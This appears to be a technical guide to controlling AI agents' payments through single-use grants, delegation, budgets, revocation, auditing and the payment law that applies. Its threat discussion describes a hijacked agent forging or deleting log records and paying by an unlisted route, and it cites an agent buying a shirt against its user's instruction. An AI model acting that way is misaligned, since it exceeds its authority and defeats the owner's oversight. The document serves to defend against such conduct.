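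| Payments in a batch | Corrections allowed | Reduction, AMLSim | Reduction, controlled scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 8.20% | 2.88% |
| 8 | 2 | 14.38% | 8.40% |
| 16 | 4 | 16.23% | 10.12% |
| 32 | 8 | 16.71% | 12.18% |
| 64 | 16 | 16.88% | 12.52% |

With only one correction allowed in a batch of 64, the AMLSim reduction fell to 1.32%. The researchers also tested the controlled scenarios without regrouping the amounts. Across 760 of these payment sequences, with one correction allowed, the reduction was only 2.69%, from $155,712 to $151,516. The count limit helped in 286 sequences and made no difference in 474. In the local MetaMask test, with eight payments and two corrections, the worst wrong total fell by 13.74%.

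A further comparison gave a reduction of at least 25.46%, but this was measured against looser limits on the whole batch. Only 54 of its 1,476 constructed cases could run every approved plan. The researchers call the study exploratory and say they tried more batch sizes and limits after early results showed small gains. The 2.69% figure is probably a better guide for a firm that allows one correction, although the replacements in those sequences were still invented.

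The proof assumes that the issuer and the executor are trustworthy, that every route to the money uses the same counter, and that signing a new authorization doesn't reset that counter. It also assumes that the approved plans look identical to the executor until the payments fall due. The totals exclude refunds and recovered money, and the paper doesn't estimate how often attackers take over agents. Three of the four authors work at a company called FluxA, but a payer doesn't need special software to benefit, because an ordinary count limit with the right scope works just as well.

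Replacing a payment before cancelling the old one can result in paying twice. *ActWithin* cites an audit of the City University of New York that found a duplicate payment of $544. Someone cashed the original check before the university placed a stop on it, and the university never recovered the payment.

If a payment can wait until the executor verifies the current plan, its risk under the model drops to zero. For most supplier bills, waiting a day is therefore better than any limit on corrections.

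### Passing authority to another agent

An agent may give part of its work to a helper, but it can't pass on a single-use grant by itself because the grant names the permitted redeemer's key. If a helper needs to pay invoice 4417, the issuer can replace the grant with one that names the helper. The obligation and the reserved amount stay the same, so the replacement doesn't increase the total that can be spent.

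Broader permissions are harder to pass on safely. Vauban Research's *x402 Delegation Binding for Agentic HTTP Pipelines* (2026), an individual Internet-Draft that expires on 26 November, defines a "DelegationGrant" for x402 payments, which is a standing permission rather than a single-use grant. It names one agent, lists the allowed merchants and currencies, and limits spending per payment and per period. By default, the agent can't pass it on. If the payer allows the agent to do so, each new permission must have its own nonce and allow one fewer further delegation.

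The draft limits the chain's length but not its number of branches. Suppose an agent may spend $10 a day and lets three helpers spend $10 a day each. The draft has no rule that deducts the helpers' spending from the agent's cap, so the four could spend $40 a day. Vauban Research's *x402 V2 Payment Lifecycle Finite State Machine* (2026), a companion draft, recommends no more than eight steps. If the first step is to one agent and every agent then appoints three helpers, the eighth step reaches 2,187 agents, which could together spend $21,870 a day.

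*Concordat* has a better rule, in which the software subtracts each helper's allowance from the agent's own. An agent with $10 could give three helpers $3 each and keep $1, and the total would still be $10. A helper also can't have an unlimited allowance where the agent's is limited.

The two drafts also conflict on reuse. The companion draft lets one DelegationGrant authorize many payments, but under the binding draft the payment service uses up the nonce on first verification and rejects it afterwards, so the cap per period would have little effect. A developer has to resolve this conflict before relying on either draft. AP2 doesn't settle the question, because its current specification excludes delegation from one shopping agent to another.

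### Budgets for very small payments

An agent with $10 a day could make about 1,800 purchases at $0.0055 each, the median in You and colleagues' sample of x402 payments. That is too many for a person to approve one by one, so a person should approve the budget, and the issuer should then automatically sign an exact grant for each purchase. The worked example in Vauban Research's binding draft sets suitable limits for this kind of spending, at most $0.50 per payment and $10 per day.

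For the payer, the budget is a standing permission. The grants are still useful because each one fixes the seller, the price and the order, and a copy of a grant can't produce a second payment. Someone who takes over the agent can waste up to $10 a day on listed sellers but can't send the whole amount to a payee who isn't on the list.

A software bug is perhaps the more likely danger. Khan describes retry loops that spend only a few cents per attempt but can total thousands of dollars before anyone notices. An agent that buys the same $0.0055 file ten times a second would spend $198 an hour. A $10 budget would stop it after about three minutes, and a limit on repeat purchases of the same item would stop it sooner.

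Writing every reservation to a central ledger might take too long to be worthwhile for a small purchase. The ledger can instead give a local issuer $1 at a time, enough for about 180 payments. The local issuer signs grants against that dollar and requests another when the dollar is used up. If the issuer crashes, at most $1 stays reserved until someone has compared the issued grants with the payments. Several local issuers can work this way without exceeding the $10 limit, because the ledger deducts each dollar before releasing it.

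The firm shouldn't let the agent refill its own budget. With an automatic $10 top-up whenever the balance runs low, the agent could spend any amount in a day despite a $10 daily limit.

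## Setting the expiry and revoking a grant

An unused grant for invoice 4417 ties up $1,840.00 of the firm's budget until it expires or someone revokes it. Until then, the agent can redeem it even if the firm has changed its mind about the bill. The agent needs enough time to finish a checkout and retry after a failed connection, but the longer the grant lasts, the more time there is for the firm to change its mind while the agent can still redeem it.

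| Window | What fails | What is exposed |
|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | The bank's system goes down for ten minutes, and the agent needs a new grant. | $1,840.00, but only briefly. A copy left in a log is soon useless. |
| 1 hour | The bank is closed for maintenance overnight, or the firm wants to wait for Friday's delivery. | $1,840.00 until the hour is up. |
| 30 days | Hardly anything fails for lack of time. | The firm rejects the brochures, and three weeks later the agent pays for them anyway. |

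If the firm's $2,500 daily cap counts live grants, the 30-day grant also leaves only $660 for other bills until the agent redeems it or it expires.

A thief gains little from a long expiry window, because the money can only go to Northgate. The bigger danger is that the agent pays a bill the firm no longer owes. One hour seems right for most supplier bills, as long as the hour starts when the issuer signs the grant. If it started with the agent's request, it could run out while the bookkeeper was in a long meeting.

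The grant in earlier examples ran from Wednesday to Friday because the firm approved the bill two days before paying it. The firm could instead let the approval last until Friday and have the issuer sign a one-hour grant when the agent is ready to pay. The issuer would then check the firm's records again just before the payment. This wouldn't reduce the exposure to a compromised agent, which could still ask for the grant at any time before Friday.

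The expiry time should limit when the executor may send the payment, not when the bank must finish it. If the executor sends the payment at 10:59 and the grant expires at 11:00, the executor still has to track the payment until the bank confirms the outcome. If the executor instead crashes before contacting the bank and restarts at 14:00, it should refuse to send the payment, and the issuer can sign a new grant.

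### AP2's rules on expiry

AP2 makes the expiry time optional in closed mandates, but recommends giving open ones the shortest validity period that lets the agent complete its task. That period can still be long if the task is to buy concert tickets as soon as they go on sale.

An open mandate's expiry time can limit the closed mandates that depend on it, but a user who directly approves a purchase doesn't sign an open mandate. In AP2's example of such a purchase, neither closed mandate has an expiry time, and the user's signing credential is valid until September 2029. The merchant must still check that the order matches its latest version, so an old mandate may not work.

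AP2 has no procedure for revoking a mandate, although it allows payment companies to invalidate payment tokens they have already issued. If a user deletes a mandate in the agent's app, AP2 provides no way to notify the credential provider, so the user has to trust the agent not to use a copy of it.

### When clocks disagree

A five-minute grant lasts eight minutes if the executor's clock is three minutes slow, and two minutes if it is three minutes fast. A fast clock at the issuer can make a new grant appear to start in the future, so the executor refuses it. The simplest remedy is for the issuer and executor to read the time from the database that holds the grant register. The grant should also give its expiry as an exact time in UTC, because "Friday" ends at different times in New York and London.

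The reference code in Ethereum's EIP-3009 standard accepts a payment only if the time on the blockchain's clock is later than the payment's start time and earlier than its end time. If a payer sets the start to "now" on a computer whose clock runs slightly fast, the contract may reject the payment. The standard's example avoids this by setting the start to zero and the end to one hour ahead.

### Ways to revoke a grant

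| Method | Who must be reachable | How long it takes |
|---|---|---|
| Marking the grant as revoked at the executor | The executor's register | Milliseconds |
| Checking the grant's status with the issuer before payment | The issuer, at the time of each payment | Works from the next check |
| Publishing a revocation list | The issuer when it updates the list, and the list's server when the executor fetches it | Usually minutes |
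| Cancelling an EIP-3009 authorization | The payer's signing key and the blockchain | Until the blockchain confirms the cancellation |
| Closing a virtual card | The card issuer | Usually seconds, but only for new authorizations |

The first method is the best for a firm with its own executor. The firm should mark the grant instead of deleting it, because some registers treat a missing nonce as unused. The command resembles the one that reserves a grant:

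```
UPDATE grants SET state = 'revoked'
WHERE nonce = :nonce AND state = 'issued'
```

A status check makes sense if someone else runs the executor. As with its other checks, the executor should refuse to pay if it gets no answer.

A published list lets many merchants check mandates without contacting the issuer each time, but merchants learn of revocations late. In the design documented by oid4pay, a payment authorization project, the server rebuilds its list every 60 seconds, and merchants fetch it every five minutes. A revocation could therefore take up to six minutes to reach a merchant, and a five-minute grant would have expired by then.

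An issuer can also revoke short-lived credentials without a revocation list. *The Revocation Horizon* describes a scheme in which an agent's credentials stop working unless the issuer keeps sending a signal called a heartbeat. A revoked credential can keep working for at most its validity period plus the heartbeat interval plus the clock error. If these are five minutes, one minute and five seconds, the maximum is 6 minutes 5 seconds.

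If the firm pays in stablecoins, marking the grant as revoked stops the executor from signing a new authorization but doesn't affect one it has already released. The firm would have to cancel that one on the blockchain. EIP-3009 makes the cancellation function optional, so the firm should check that its token has it. The services that submit transactions and the computers that assemble blocks decide the order of pending transactions, so a payment can go through even if the firm submitted the cancellation first.

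A delay before payment gives the owner more time to revoke the grant. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) gives an example in which a $50,000 trade must wait 64 blocks and a revocation takes about 20 blocks to become final. A revocation submitted five blocks into the wait is final at block 25 and stops the trade, but one submitted at block 50 isn't final until block 70, which is too late. A payer can create a similar delay with EIP-3009 by setting the start time a few minutes ahead, although a seller that delivers immediately probably won't accept it.

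### The race between revocation and payment

Suppose the bookkeeper learns on Friday morning that the brochures are damaged, just as the agent redeems the grant.

| Time | What happens |
|---|---|
| 10:00:00.000 | The agent presents the grant. |
| 10:00:00.005 | The executor changes its state from "issued" to "reserved". |
| 10:00:00.200 | The bookkeeper presses "revoke", but the command changes no rows. |
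| 10:00:00.300 | The executor sends the payment to the bank. |
| 10:00:02.000 | The bank confirms that it has paid Northgate $1,840.00. |

If the bookkeeper's command had reached the register before 10:00:00.005, the executor's command would have changed no rows, and Northgate would have received nothing. Revocation therefore works only if the register records it before redemption begins. If it comes too late, the screen should show that the payment is already in progress, because someone who sees "revoked" will assume that the money is safe.

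The firm can still stop the payment in one case, when the executor crashes after reserving a grant but before contacting the bank. This requires the executor to use another conditional command to change the grant's status from "reserved" to "submitted", and the revocation must change "reserved" to "revoked" before the executor makes that change.

Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *When Does Authorization End?*, demonstrated the same race in Kafka, software that passes messages between programs. He paused a write request just after Kafka authorized it, then revoked the permission. Every server applied the revocation, but the paused request still went through. His fix blocks new uses of the permission and reports the revocation as complete only when earlier requests have finished. In his test deployment, this removed the race without blocking unrelated requests. A payment system should do the same,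 and show "stopping" until it has confirmed the outcome of every payment in progress.

### Grants in the submitted or unknown state

If the firm wants to cancel after the executor has sent a payment, the executor should record the request and ask the bank to stop the payment, if the bank allows this. It should leave the grant's state as "submitted" or "unknown", not "revoked", until the bank gives a final answer. Until then, the rule against issuing another grant or paying by hand still applies. If the bank did pay, the firm has to try to get the money back.

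In *TrustBound*, Nandi, Bose and colleagues (2026) describe a travel business whose agent requests a $200 hotel payment. When no reply arrives, the business pauses the agent, but the payment may already have gone through, or it may go through minutes later. They point out that a timeout, a stopped agent or a cancellation request doesn't prove that a payment can no longer happen.

They built a payment service around this idea and tested it with a simulated payment provider. Software clients that only retried the payment or checked the service's stored status resolved none of their eight cases. Clients that made the service check the outcome with the provider resolved six of eight. In the other two, the payment was still pending at the provider, so leaving them open was correct. The service never sent the same payment twice, however often the clients retried.

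An early version of the service had a bug that other developers could easily repeat. One worker read a payment's status as unfinished and paused. A second worker recorded the final result, and then the first tried to apply the outdated status. The service recorded a conflict that it could never resolve. The researchers fixed this by locking the register from the time a worker asks the provider for the status until it saves the answer. A slow provider can then hold up every other worker, so the request needs a time limit.

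### Stopping all of an agent's grants

Suppose the firm discovers that an attacker controls its agent. Revoking the grants one by one isn't enough, because the agent can request more in the meantime. The order of the steps matters:

1. The issuer stops signing grants for the agent.
2. The executor marks all of the agent's "issued" grants as revoked.
3. The executor follows every payment in progress until the bank gives a final answer.
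4. Someone compares the bank's records with the register.

Nandi and colleagues proved that a similar procedure accounts for every past payment and rules out further ones if all payments go through the service and the provider reports truthfully. They also simulated a payment that bypassed the service. The service's records were identical in both runs, although the total paid was $2.00 in one and $3.00 in the other, so the firm needs the fourth step. The proof doesn't cover partial captures or refunds, and the main tests didn't use a real bank or processor.

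The register should store the agent, the signing key and the approver with each grant, so the firm can find every grant connected to any of them. If a thief steals the bookkeeper's phone, the firm can revoke every grant approved on it since the theft and have someone else review those bills.

A stolen issuer key is more serious, because the thief can sign new grants. The executor must reject every grant signed with that key, including those dated before the theft, because the thief can backdate a forged grant. The issuer then has to reissue the genuine unused grants under a new key. If the executor accepts only grants that the issuer has already entered in the register, a thief with just the key can't use a forged grant, but the firm should still replace the key.

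OAuth's standard method for revoking access works on one token at a time. *OAuth 2.0 Agent Authorization Explicit Revocation* (Chen and Su, 2026) proposes revoking an agent's tokens as a batch, along with any tokens derived from them. The draft was due to expire on 29 October.

### Grants already passed on

If the agent has passed invoice 4417 to a helper, the live grant names the helper's key, so a search for the agent's key won't find it. The register also needs to record which agent the work came from.

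Shutting down the helper completely may be the wrong response if it also works for another agent. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) considers a worker that serves two independent authorities. Suppose the helper works for both the purchasing agent and the travel agent. If the firm stops the purchasing agent, it should revoke only the grants that came from that agent.

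Zhu and Wang also show that stopping the agent's program and revoking its token may not be enough, because a queue may already have accepted a message that another worker will act on later. Their system reports that an authority is fully stopped only when it has evidence accounting for the outstanding work in every part of the system. If any of that evidence is missing, it reports "indeterminate", and a timeout never changes that result to a success. A firm should treat an unresponsive helper's status as indeterminate too, and have the executor refuse the helper's grants.

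Revocation may not release the firm from orders the agent has already placed. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) explains that under common law, a business can remain bound to someone who deals with its agent in good faith and hasn't heard that the agent's authority has ended. If the agent has been ordering brochures by email, the firm should tell Northgate immediately that the agent is no longer authorized to order.

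### Getting the money back

Revoking the grant after the executor has paid does not reverse the payment. The firm's options for recovering the money depend on how it paid and whether Northgate cooperates.

| Situation | Card | Bank transfer | Stablecoin |
|---|---|---|---|
| The money hasn't moved yet | Northgate can void the authorization. | The firm's bank may be able to cancel a transfer it hasn't sent. | The firm can try to cancel the authorization. |
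| Northgate has the money and agrees to return it | Refund to the card | A new transfer back to the firm | A new transfer back to the firm |
| Northgate refuses | Chargeback | Recall request, which may fail | Usually legal action, unless the money is in escrow |

A void cancels a card authorization before the merchant captures the money. If Northgate neither captures nor voids, the authorization eventually lapses. *HoldSpec* (Sharma, 2026) compared two payment processors' documentation and found that online Visa authorizations last 7 days at Stripe and 10 at Adyen. Closing the virtual card doesn't release the money sooner or prevent the capture.

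If Northgate captures $920.00 for the first load and the second never arrives, the other $920.00 may stay reserved. The merchant releases it by making a final capture of zero under Stripe's option for several captures, or by cancelling the remainder under Adyen's equivalent. The firm would then need a refund only for anything wrong with the first load.

A refund is a new payment from the merchant, so the merchant must be willing and able to pay it. In a chargeback, the card issuer reverses the payment through the card network, and the merchant can contest it. The firm shouldn't pursue both at once without telling Northgate, or it could get $3,680.00 back for a $1,840.00 bill.

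A recall is weaker than a chargeback. The firm's bank asks the recipient's bank to return the transfer, but that bank usually needs its customer's consent. If the $1,840.00 went to a thief, the thief won't agree and may already have emptied the account, so the firm should call its bank as soon as it notices the theft. The firm can't recall a confirmed stablecoin transfer.

A refund should never make the original grant usable again. If Northgate returns the $1,840.00 and later delivers good brochures, the firm should approve a new grant. The refund shouldn't automatically increase the agent's budget either, because a dishonest supplier could refund one payment to make room for another before anyone reviewed the first.

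## Auditing payments and settling disputes

To get a refund from Northgate or a chargeback from its card issuer, the firm has to show what it approved and what it paid. It should keep seven records for invoice 4417.

| Record | What it contains | Who signs it |
|---|---|---|
| Request | Supplier 118, invoice 4417, $1,840.00 and purchase order 2093 | The agent |
| Evidence | The invoice, the purchase order, the directory entry and the screen the bookkeeper saw | The issuer |
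| Approval | The bookkeeper's answer, the time and a hash of the terms | The bookkeeper's device, or the issuer if a policy approved the bill |
| Grant | The payee, the amount and the other terms | The issuer |
| Redemption attempts | Every attempt, including refused ones, with the reason for refusal | The agent signs the attempt, and the executor signs the result |
| Confirmation | The bank's payment number, the amount and the time | The bank, if it offers signed confirmations |
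| Receipt | The outcome and a hash of the grant | The executor |

Evidence of what the customer reviewed is easy to leave out because the payment works without it. *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026), an analysis by the US law firm Goodwin, advises that a checkbox isn't enough and that the record should establish what the customer reviewed, when, and under what conditions. If the record contained only "approved, 10:02", nobody could tell later whether the screen had shown Northgate's real account or a thief's.

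In advice published by the UK law firm Pinsent Masons, a lawyer also recommends logging the agent's inputs, outputs and decision steps. These logs can help explain a mistake, but a model's account of its own reasoning doesn't prove why it acted.

### Keeping the agent away from the records

An attacker who controls the agent might try to swap the forged email for a clean one, delete the refused attempts or invent a receipt. The agent may therefore add log entries but must not be able to change or delete them.

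A signature reveals a changed entry but not a missing one. A hash chain can reveal both:

1. The log's software hashes each new entry together with the previous entry's hash.
2. It stores the result with the new entry.
3. If someone later changes or removes an earlier entry, the hashes after it no longer match.

An administrator who controls the whole log could still recompute every hash or cut off the most recent entries. To prevent this, the firm can send the latest hash to its accountant or a timestamping service every day. An individual draft at the IETF requires at least one independent timestamp for the compliance receipts it describes and sets a minimum time for keeping them.

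### Six tests for an auditor

The auditor should start with a statement that comes directly from the bank, because the firm's own log can't reveal payments that bypassed it.

| Test | How the auditor runs it |
|---|---|
| Every payment has exactly one grant. | Look up each of the bank's payment numbers in the executor's log and find the grant. |
| No grant has two payments. | Count the payments for each grant. |
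| The payee and amount match. | Compare the account and amount on the statement with the grant. |
| The payment falls inside the window. | Compare the time the executor sent the payment with the grant's start and expiry times. |
| Live grants never exceeded the budget. | Replay the log in order, adding each grant when the issuer signs it and removing it if it expires unused or someone revokes it. |
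| No payment left the account by another route. | Check that the executor's log contains every payment on the statement. |

The window test uses the time a payment was sent because a bank may not post Friday evening's payment until Monday. In the budget test, if the cap covers a rolling day, a paid grant should keep counting toward it for 24 hours. For cards, the auditor should treat all captures from one authorization as one payment and compare their total with the grant. The firm should also run the tests on every other account and card the agent might have access to.

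### Five payments to Northgate Print

Suppose the auditor reviews November's payments to Northgate. The firm has a $2,500 daily cap, and all five payments went to the right account.

| Bank's number | Sent | Amount | Invoice | Grant | Grant's window |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B1 | 3 November, 09:20 | $410.00 | 4402 | G51 | 09:00–10:00 |
| B2 | 13 November, 10:05 | $1,840.00 | 4417 | G58 | 10:00–11:00 |
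| B3 | 13 November, 10:41 | $1,840.00 | 4417 | G58 | 10:00–11:00 |
| B4 | 17 November, 15:30 | $620.00 | 4425 | None | None |
| B5 | 24 November, 11:12 | $275.00 | 4430 | G66 | 11:00–12:00 |

Counting the payments for each grant finds the duplicate:

```
SELECT grant_id, COUNT(*), SUM(amount)
FROM bank_payments
WHERE grant_id IS NOT NULL
GROUP BY grant_id
HAVING COUNT(*) > 1
```

The query returns G58, with two payments totalling $3,680.00. Without the `WHERE` line, it would also group all payments that have no grant and could report them as duplicates.

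No other test catches B3. It has a grant, the payee and amount match, and the executor sent it within the hour. It also passes the budget test, because the issuer signed only one grant for $1,840.00 that day. The auditor should also add up the bank's payments for each day, which would show that $3,680.00 left the account under a $2,500 cap.

B4 fails the first test because it has no grant, and the last because it isn't in the executor's log. Someone therefore paid by another route, such as the bank's website or a login that the agent found. If B4 were in the log, the executor would have a bug that let it pay without a grant. There may be an innocent explanation, such as the bookkeeper paying invoice 4425 by hand while the executor was down. The firm should require a signed approval for manual payments too, or the auditor can't distinguish them from theft.

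Comparing the totals would also have shown a problem. The bank paid Northgate $4,985.00, but the three grants total $2,525.00. The $2,460.00 difference is the duplicate plus B4.

None of the six tests catches a false entry in the supplier directory, so the auditor should also list every account that changed during the month and look for a record of the call that confirmed each change.

### AP2's receipts and dispute checks

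AP2 defines a receipt as a record signed by the party that verified the mandate, so the agent can't produce one. The merchant signs a checkout receipt, and the merchant's payment processor signs a payment receipt. Each contains a status, the issuer's name, the time and a hash of the closed mandate. The payment receipt also has a payment number and, if the payment succeeded, can include confirmation numbers from the processor and the card network.

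Neither receipt contains the amount. If Northgate got an authorization for $1,840.00 and later captured $2,116.00, the payment receipt could look the same as one for an honest charge. An auditor has to take the approved amount from the mandate and the actual amount from the card statement.

In a dispute, AP2 requires five checks:

1. Verify the checkout mandate by the merchant's rules, including any limits in an open mandate.
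2. Recompute the hash of the merchant's signed order from the order itself.
3. Confirm that the checkout receipt contains the hash of this checkout mandate.
4. Verify the payment mandate by the processor's rules, using the order hash from the checkout mandate.
5. Confirm that the payment receipt contains the hash of this payment mandate.

If all five checks succeed, the parties can use the mandates as evidence of what the user and each company saw. A mandate with an expiry time will often have expired before the dispute begins, so the checker should compare its expiry time with the transaction date.

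The evidence is split between companies. The agent or the merchant can supply the checkout mandate and its receipt. The agent, the credential provider, the card network or the processor can supply the payment mandate and its receipt. A bank that wants to know what the customer bought therefore has to ask the agent or the merchant, and the merchant may be the other side in the dispute. AP2 suggests an automated way to request the checkout mandate by its transaction identifier but doesn't define one. It also doesn't specify how long companies must keep the records or how to decide disputes, so a payer should keep its own copies.

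### Proof of approval and responsibility for the loss

Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026), an article by Aashis Luitel from The Conversation, questions how much such records help. Luitel imagines a shopper who tells an agent to find a shirt for less than $30 but not to buy it. The agent buys it anyway. The retailer has an order from the shopper's account, the agent's provider has the instruction not to buy, and the payment service has the charge. All three records may be accurate, but none connects the charge to the task.

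Luitel proposes a task reference that travels with every request and signed limits that the retailer checks before the sale. AP2 does some of this, but it doesn't decide who bears the loss, as Luitel points out in the full article, also published by Stuff as *An AI agent spent your money. Can anyone prove you authorised it?* (2026). The AI AGENT Act, a US Senate bill introduced in July 2026, would generally require agents acting for users to keep real-time records. It wouldn't expressly require a chain of evidence across companies, so it wouldn't fully close the gap in the evidence.

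Liability rules need evidence before anyone can apply them. For example, a rule that the agent's provider pays when its software disobeys instructions can't be applied if nobody can show what the instructions were. AP2's documentation says one of its main objectives is to supply evidence that helps payment networks establish principles of liability. Mondaq's *When The AI Purchase Goes Wrong, Who Pays* argues that in many of the most important disputes, who pays will be inseparable from what the parties can prove.

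The reply is right about disputes over facts. If the firm denies approving invoice 4417, a signed approval for $1,840.00 should settle the matter. But people can agree on what happened and still disagree about who is responsible. Google Cloud considers a shopper who wanted teal shoes but approved blue ones, and holds the shopper responsible because they signed for the exact product. That seems fair, but less obviously so for an open mandate such as "running shoes under $100", where the shopper approved the limits but never saw the shoes. AP2's records could document every step of that purchase, and someone would still have to decide who pays if the shopper dislikes the shoes.

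Spending grants make such cases rarer. In Luitel's example, nobody would have approved a grant for the shirt, so the executor would not have paid.

### Regulation E and debit payments

In the United States, the consequences of an agent's mistake can depend on the payment method. Regulation E covers electronic payments from consumers' bank accounts, including debit card payments. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *§ 1005.2 Definitions* treats a payment as unauthorized only if someone other than the consumer made it without actual authority and the consumer got no benefit from it. If the consumer gave that person the card, the payment doesn't count as unauthorized unless the consumer had already told the bank to stop accepting the person's payments. The official commentary gives the example of a family member or co-worker who exceeds their authority, which leaves the consumer fully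 liable.

Goodwin applies the same rule to AI agents and considers the question largely settled for disputes between customers and their banks. The regulation doesn't mention AI agents and defines a "person" as a human being or an organization, so the rule presumably applies to the company that runs the agent. Greenwood is less confident and, in *Disputes and friendly fraud in agentic commerce*, finds no definitive ruling on who is responsible for an agent's mistaken purchase. Until there is one, a consumer should assume Goodwin is right.

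A payment by someone who got the card through fraud or robbery is unauthorized, and the consumer's liability may be up to $50, up to $500 or unlimited, depending on when the payment occurred. According to the CFPB, a bank can't increase this liability on the grounds that the consumer was careless, even if they wrote the PIN on the card. So a consumer probably has some protection if their agent leaks a card number to a thief, but may have none if the agent is tricked into paying the thief directly.

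A separate executor can hold the card so that the consumer doesn't have to give it to the agent. But if another company runs the executor, the consumer has given the card to that company and may be liable when its software makes a payment the grant doesn't allow.

### Regulation Z and credit cards

Regulation Z has a similar rule for credit cards. Under the CFPB's *§ 1026.12 Special credit card provisions*, use of a card is unauthorized only if the user had no actual, implied or apparent authority and the cardholder got no benefit. A cardholder who gives someone a card and permission to use it is liable for charges that exceed that permission, unless the cardholder has told the issuer that the permission has ended.

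A cardholder's liability for truly unauthorized use is at most $50. If a thief orders online with only the card number, the issuer can't hold the cardholder liable for any amount.

These limits protect businesses too, but a card issuer that provides ten or more cards for a business's employees can agree with the business on different liability. A firm that gets a new virtual card for each grant would soon have ten. It is unclear from the regulation whether cards used only by software count, so the firm should check its card agreement.

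Consumers who pay by credit card can also raise a complaint against the card issuer if the merchant won't resolve it, up to the amount they still owe for that purchase (CFPB's *Comment for 1026.12* explains this limit). Separately, they can dispute charges for goods they didn't accept or that the merchant didn't deliver as agreed. Goodwin expects some people to use this right when they simply dislike what the agent chose, with the merchant usually bearing the loss. The right to raise a complaint against the issuer applies only to consumer credit, so the firm couldn't use it if Northgate's brochures were damaged.

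### Article 4A and business bank transfers

Most business transfers are governed by Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, which every state has adopted in nearly the same form. The Massachusetts Legislature's *Section 4A-202* lets a bank and its customer agree on a security procedure for checking payment orders. If the procedure is commercially reasonable and the bank follows it in good faith, the order generally binds the customer "whether or not authorized".

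A payment from the firm's executor therefore probably counts as the firm's own, even if a bug made the executor ignore the grant. The bank checked the executor's credentials, and they were genuine.

Under the same section, the bank must also show that it complied with any written instruction from the firm restricting which orders it may accept. The firm could protect itself by instructing its bank to accept only payments to listed accounts, up to $2,500 a day. If the bank then paid $9,000 to an unlisted account, it couldn't rely on the security procedure alone to hold the firm to the payment. The instruction must reach the bank in time for it to act and must not conflict with their written agreement.

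The firm should also be careful about declining security features. Suppose the bank offers to confirm each new payee by phone, but the firm refuses so that the executor can work overnight. If the offer was reasonable for this customer, and the firm agreed in writing to be bound by orders under a weaker procedure it chose, the law treats the weaker procedure as reasonable too.

### Visa and Mastercard rules

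Card networks often protect cardholders more than the law requires. Davis Wright Tremaine's *The Next AI Frontier* (2025) explains that the networks' "zero liability" rules protect cardholders from unauthorized charges, subject to conditions. The card issuer usually reimburses the cardholder first. It can then pass the loss to the merchant through a chargeback, unless the merchant has sufficient evidence that the payment was authorized and authenticated. Merchants therefore have a strong reason to keep signed mandates, although a mandate helps only if the network accepts it as proof.

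Visa and Mastercard have since issued rules or guidance for payments by agents. According to Goodwin's analysis, Visa requires companies that offer such payments to register with the network, verify the user's instruction, enforce controls that reflect what the user delegated, and keep records of each transaction. Following these rules probably protects a company from network fines, but customers can still sue it for exceeding their instructions.

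### Claims against the agent's provider

US law is least settled when a customer blames the company that provides the agent. Goodwin expects courts to decide case by case, based on what the user said, what the agent understood and what records exist. In its example, an agent books a flight that meets every condition the user set, but leaves only one hour to change planes, clear customs and recheck the bags. The user never mentioned connection times, but could argue that a usable ticket was an obvious condition.

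At a banking conference in November 2026, a New York enforcement attorney argued that AI providers should bear the loss when their software exceeds its instructions (PYMNTS, *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions*, 2026). This is an opinion rather than a rule, so a business should specify in its contract who bears the loss. Mondaq's *Who Said ‘Buy’?* suggests checking whether contracts with agent platforms and payment processors give the business access to the logs it would need in a dispute. Without that access, the business might have to prove its case with records that only the other side holds.

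The Legal Context Protocol, which PYMNTS covered in September 2026, is meant to fill a gap in the evidence by recording the terms a merchant offered and those the agent accepted. It also stops expensive or unfamiliar purchases until a person approves them. A traveller who approves a vacation for under $3,000 hasn't necessarily agreed to a nonrefundable fare or travel insurance. With this record, the traveller can at least show which choices the agent made alone.

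An order digest covers the terms of sale only if they are part of the order. AP2's sample order, once decoded, contains a web address for the merchant's terms of service. The hash covers the address but not the text on that page, which the merchant could change after the sale. The issuer should save a copy of the terms and include its hash in the order record, so that Northgate can't later add a rule against returning damaged brochures.

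### The UK and the European Union

UK and EU rules focus on whether the payer authorized the payment. Hogan Lovells, an international law firm, says payment providers must ultimately reimburse consumers for payments they didn't authorize, and warns that consumers may claim "my agent did it but I didn't". A bank has a good defense against this claim if the consumer approved the exact payee and amount, as dynamic linking requires, but a weaker one if the consumer approved only a broad instruction and the agent chose the seller later.

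There have probably been few such cases in the UK. Which?'s *I'm a consumer rights expert* reports that fully autonomous shopping agents aren't readily available there, largely because payment rules require active consent at the point of sale.

### Personal data and live grants in the logs

A list of someone's purchases can reveal an illness or a pregnancy, and a firm's log shows what it pays each supplier. AP2 limits what each company sees, so the payment companies get only a hash of the order. The agent also has to hide any limits in an open mandate that don't apply to the purchase, so Northgate doesn't need to know which other printers the user approved. The trusted surface can add decoy hashes to make it harder to count the hidden entries.

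A firm can protect its own log in a similar way:

1. For each sensitive field, the software generates a random salt and hashes the field with it.
2. The signed log entry contains only the hash.
3. A separate database, with fewer readers, holds the field and its salt.
4. To prove what the field contained, the firm shows the auditor both, and the auditor recomputes the hash.

To erase the field later, the firm deletes the value and the salt. The rest of the log can still be verified, but the firm can no longer prove what the field contained, so it should wait until the dispute period has ended before erasing it.

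Redacting an AP2 mandate can destroy its value as evidence. The hash in the receipt covers the details that the agent revealed, so a copy missing any of them no longer matches. The firm should keep the original under restricted access and use redacted copies for everyday work. Stuff's version of Luitel's article recommends that shared task references be short-lived and visible only to the companies involved, because even a random number can link someone's activity across services.

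Anyone who finds a live bearer authorization in a log may be able to use it, so the executor should log only a grant's identifier and hash while the grant is live. It can add the full text once the grant is paid, expired or revoked. It should not log a signed stablecoin authorization until nobody can use it any more. The executor never needs to log a full card number, because the last four digits are enough to identify the card.

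Even if every grant names who may redeem it, the firm should restrict who can read the log. A thief could use the invoice numbers and totals of approved, unpaid bills to forge convincing invoices.
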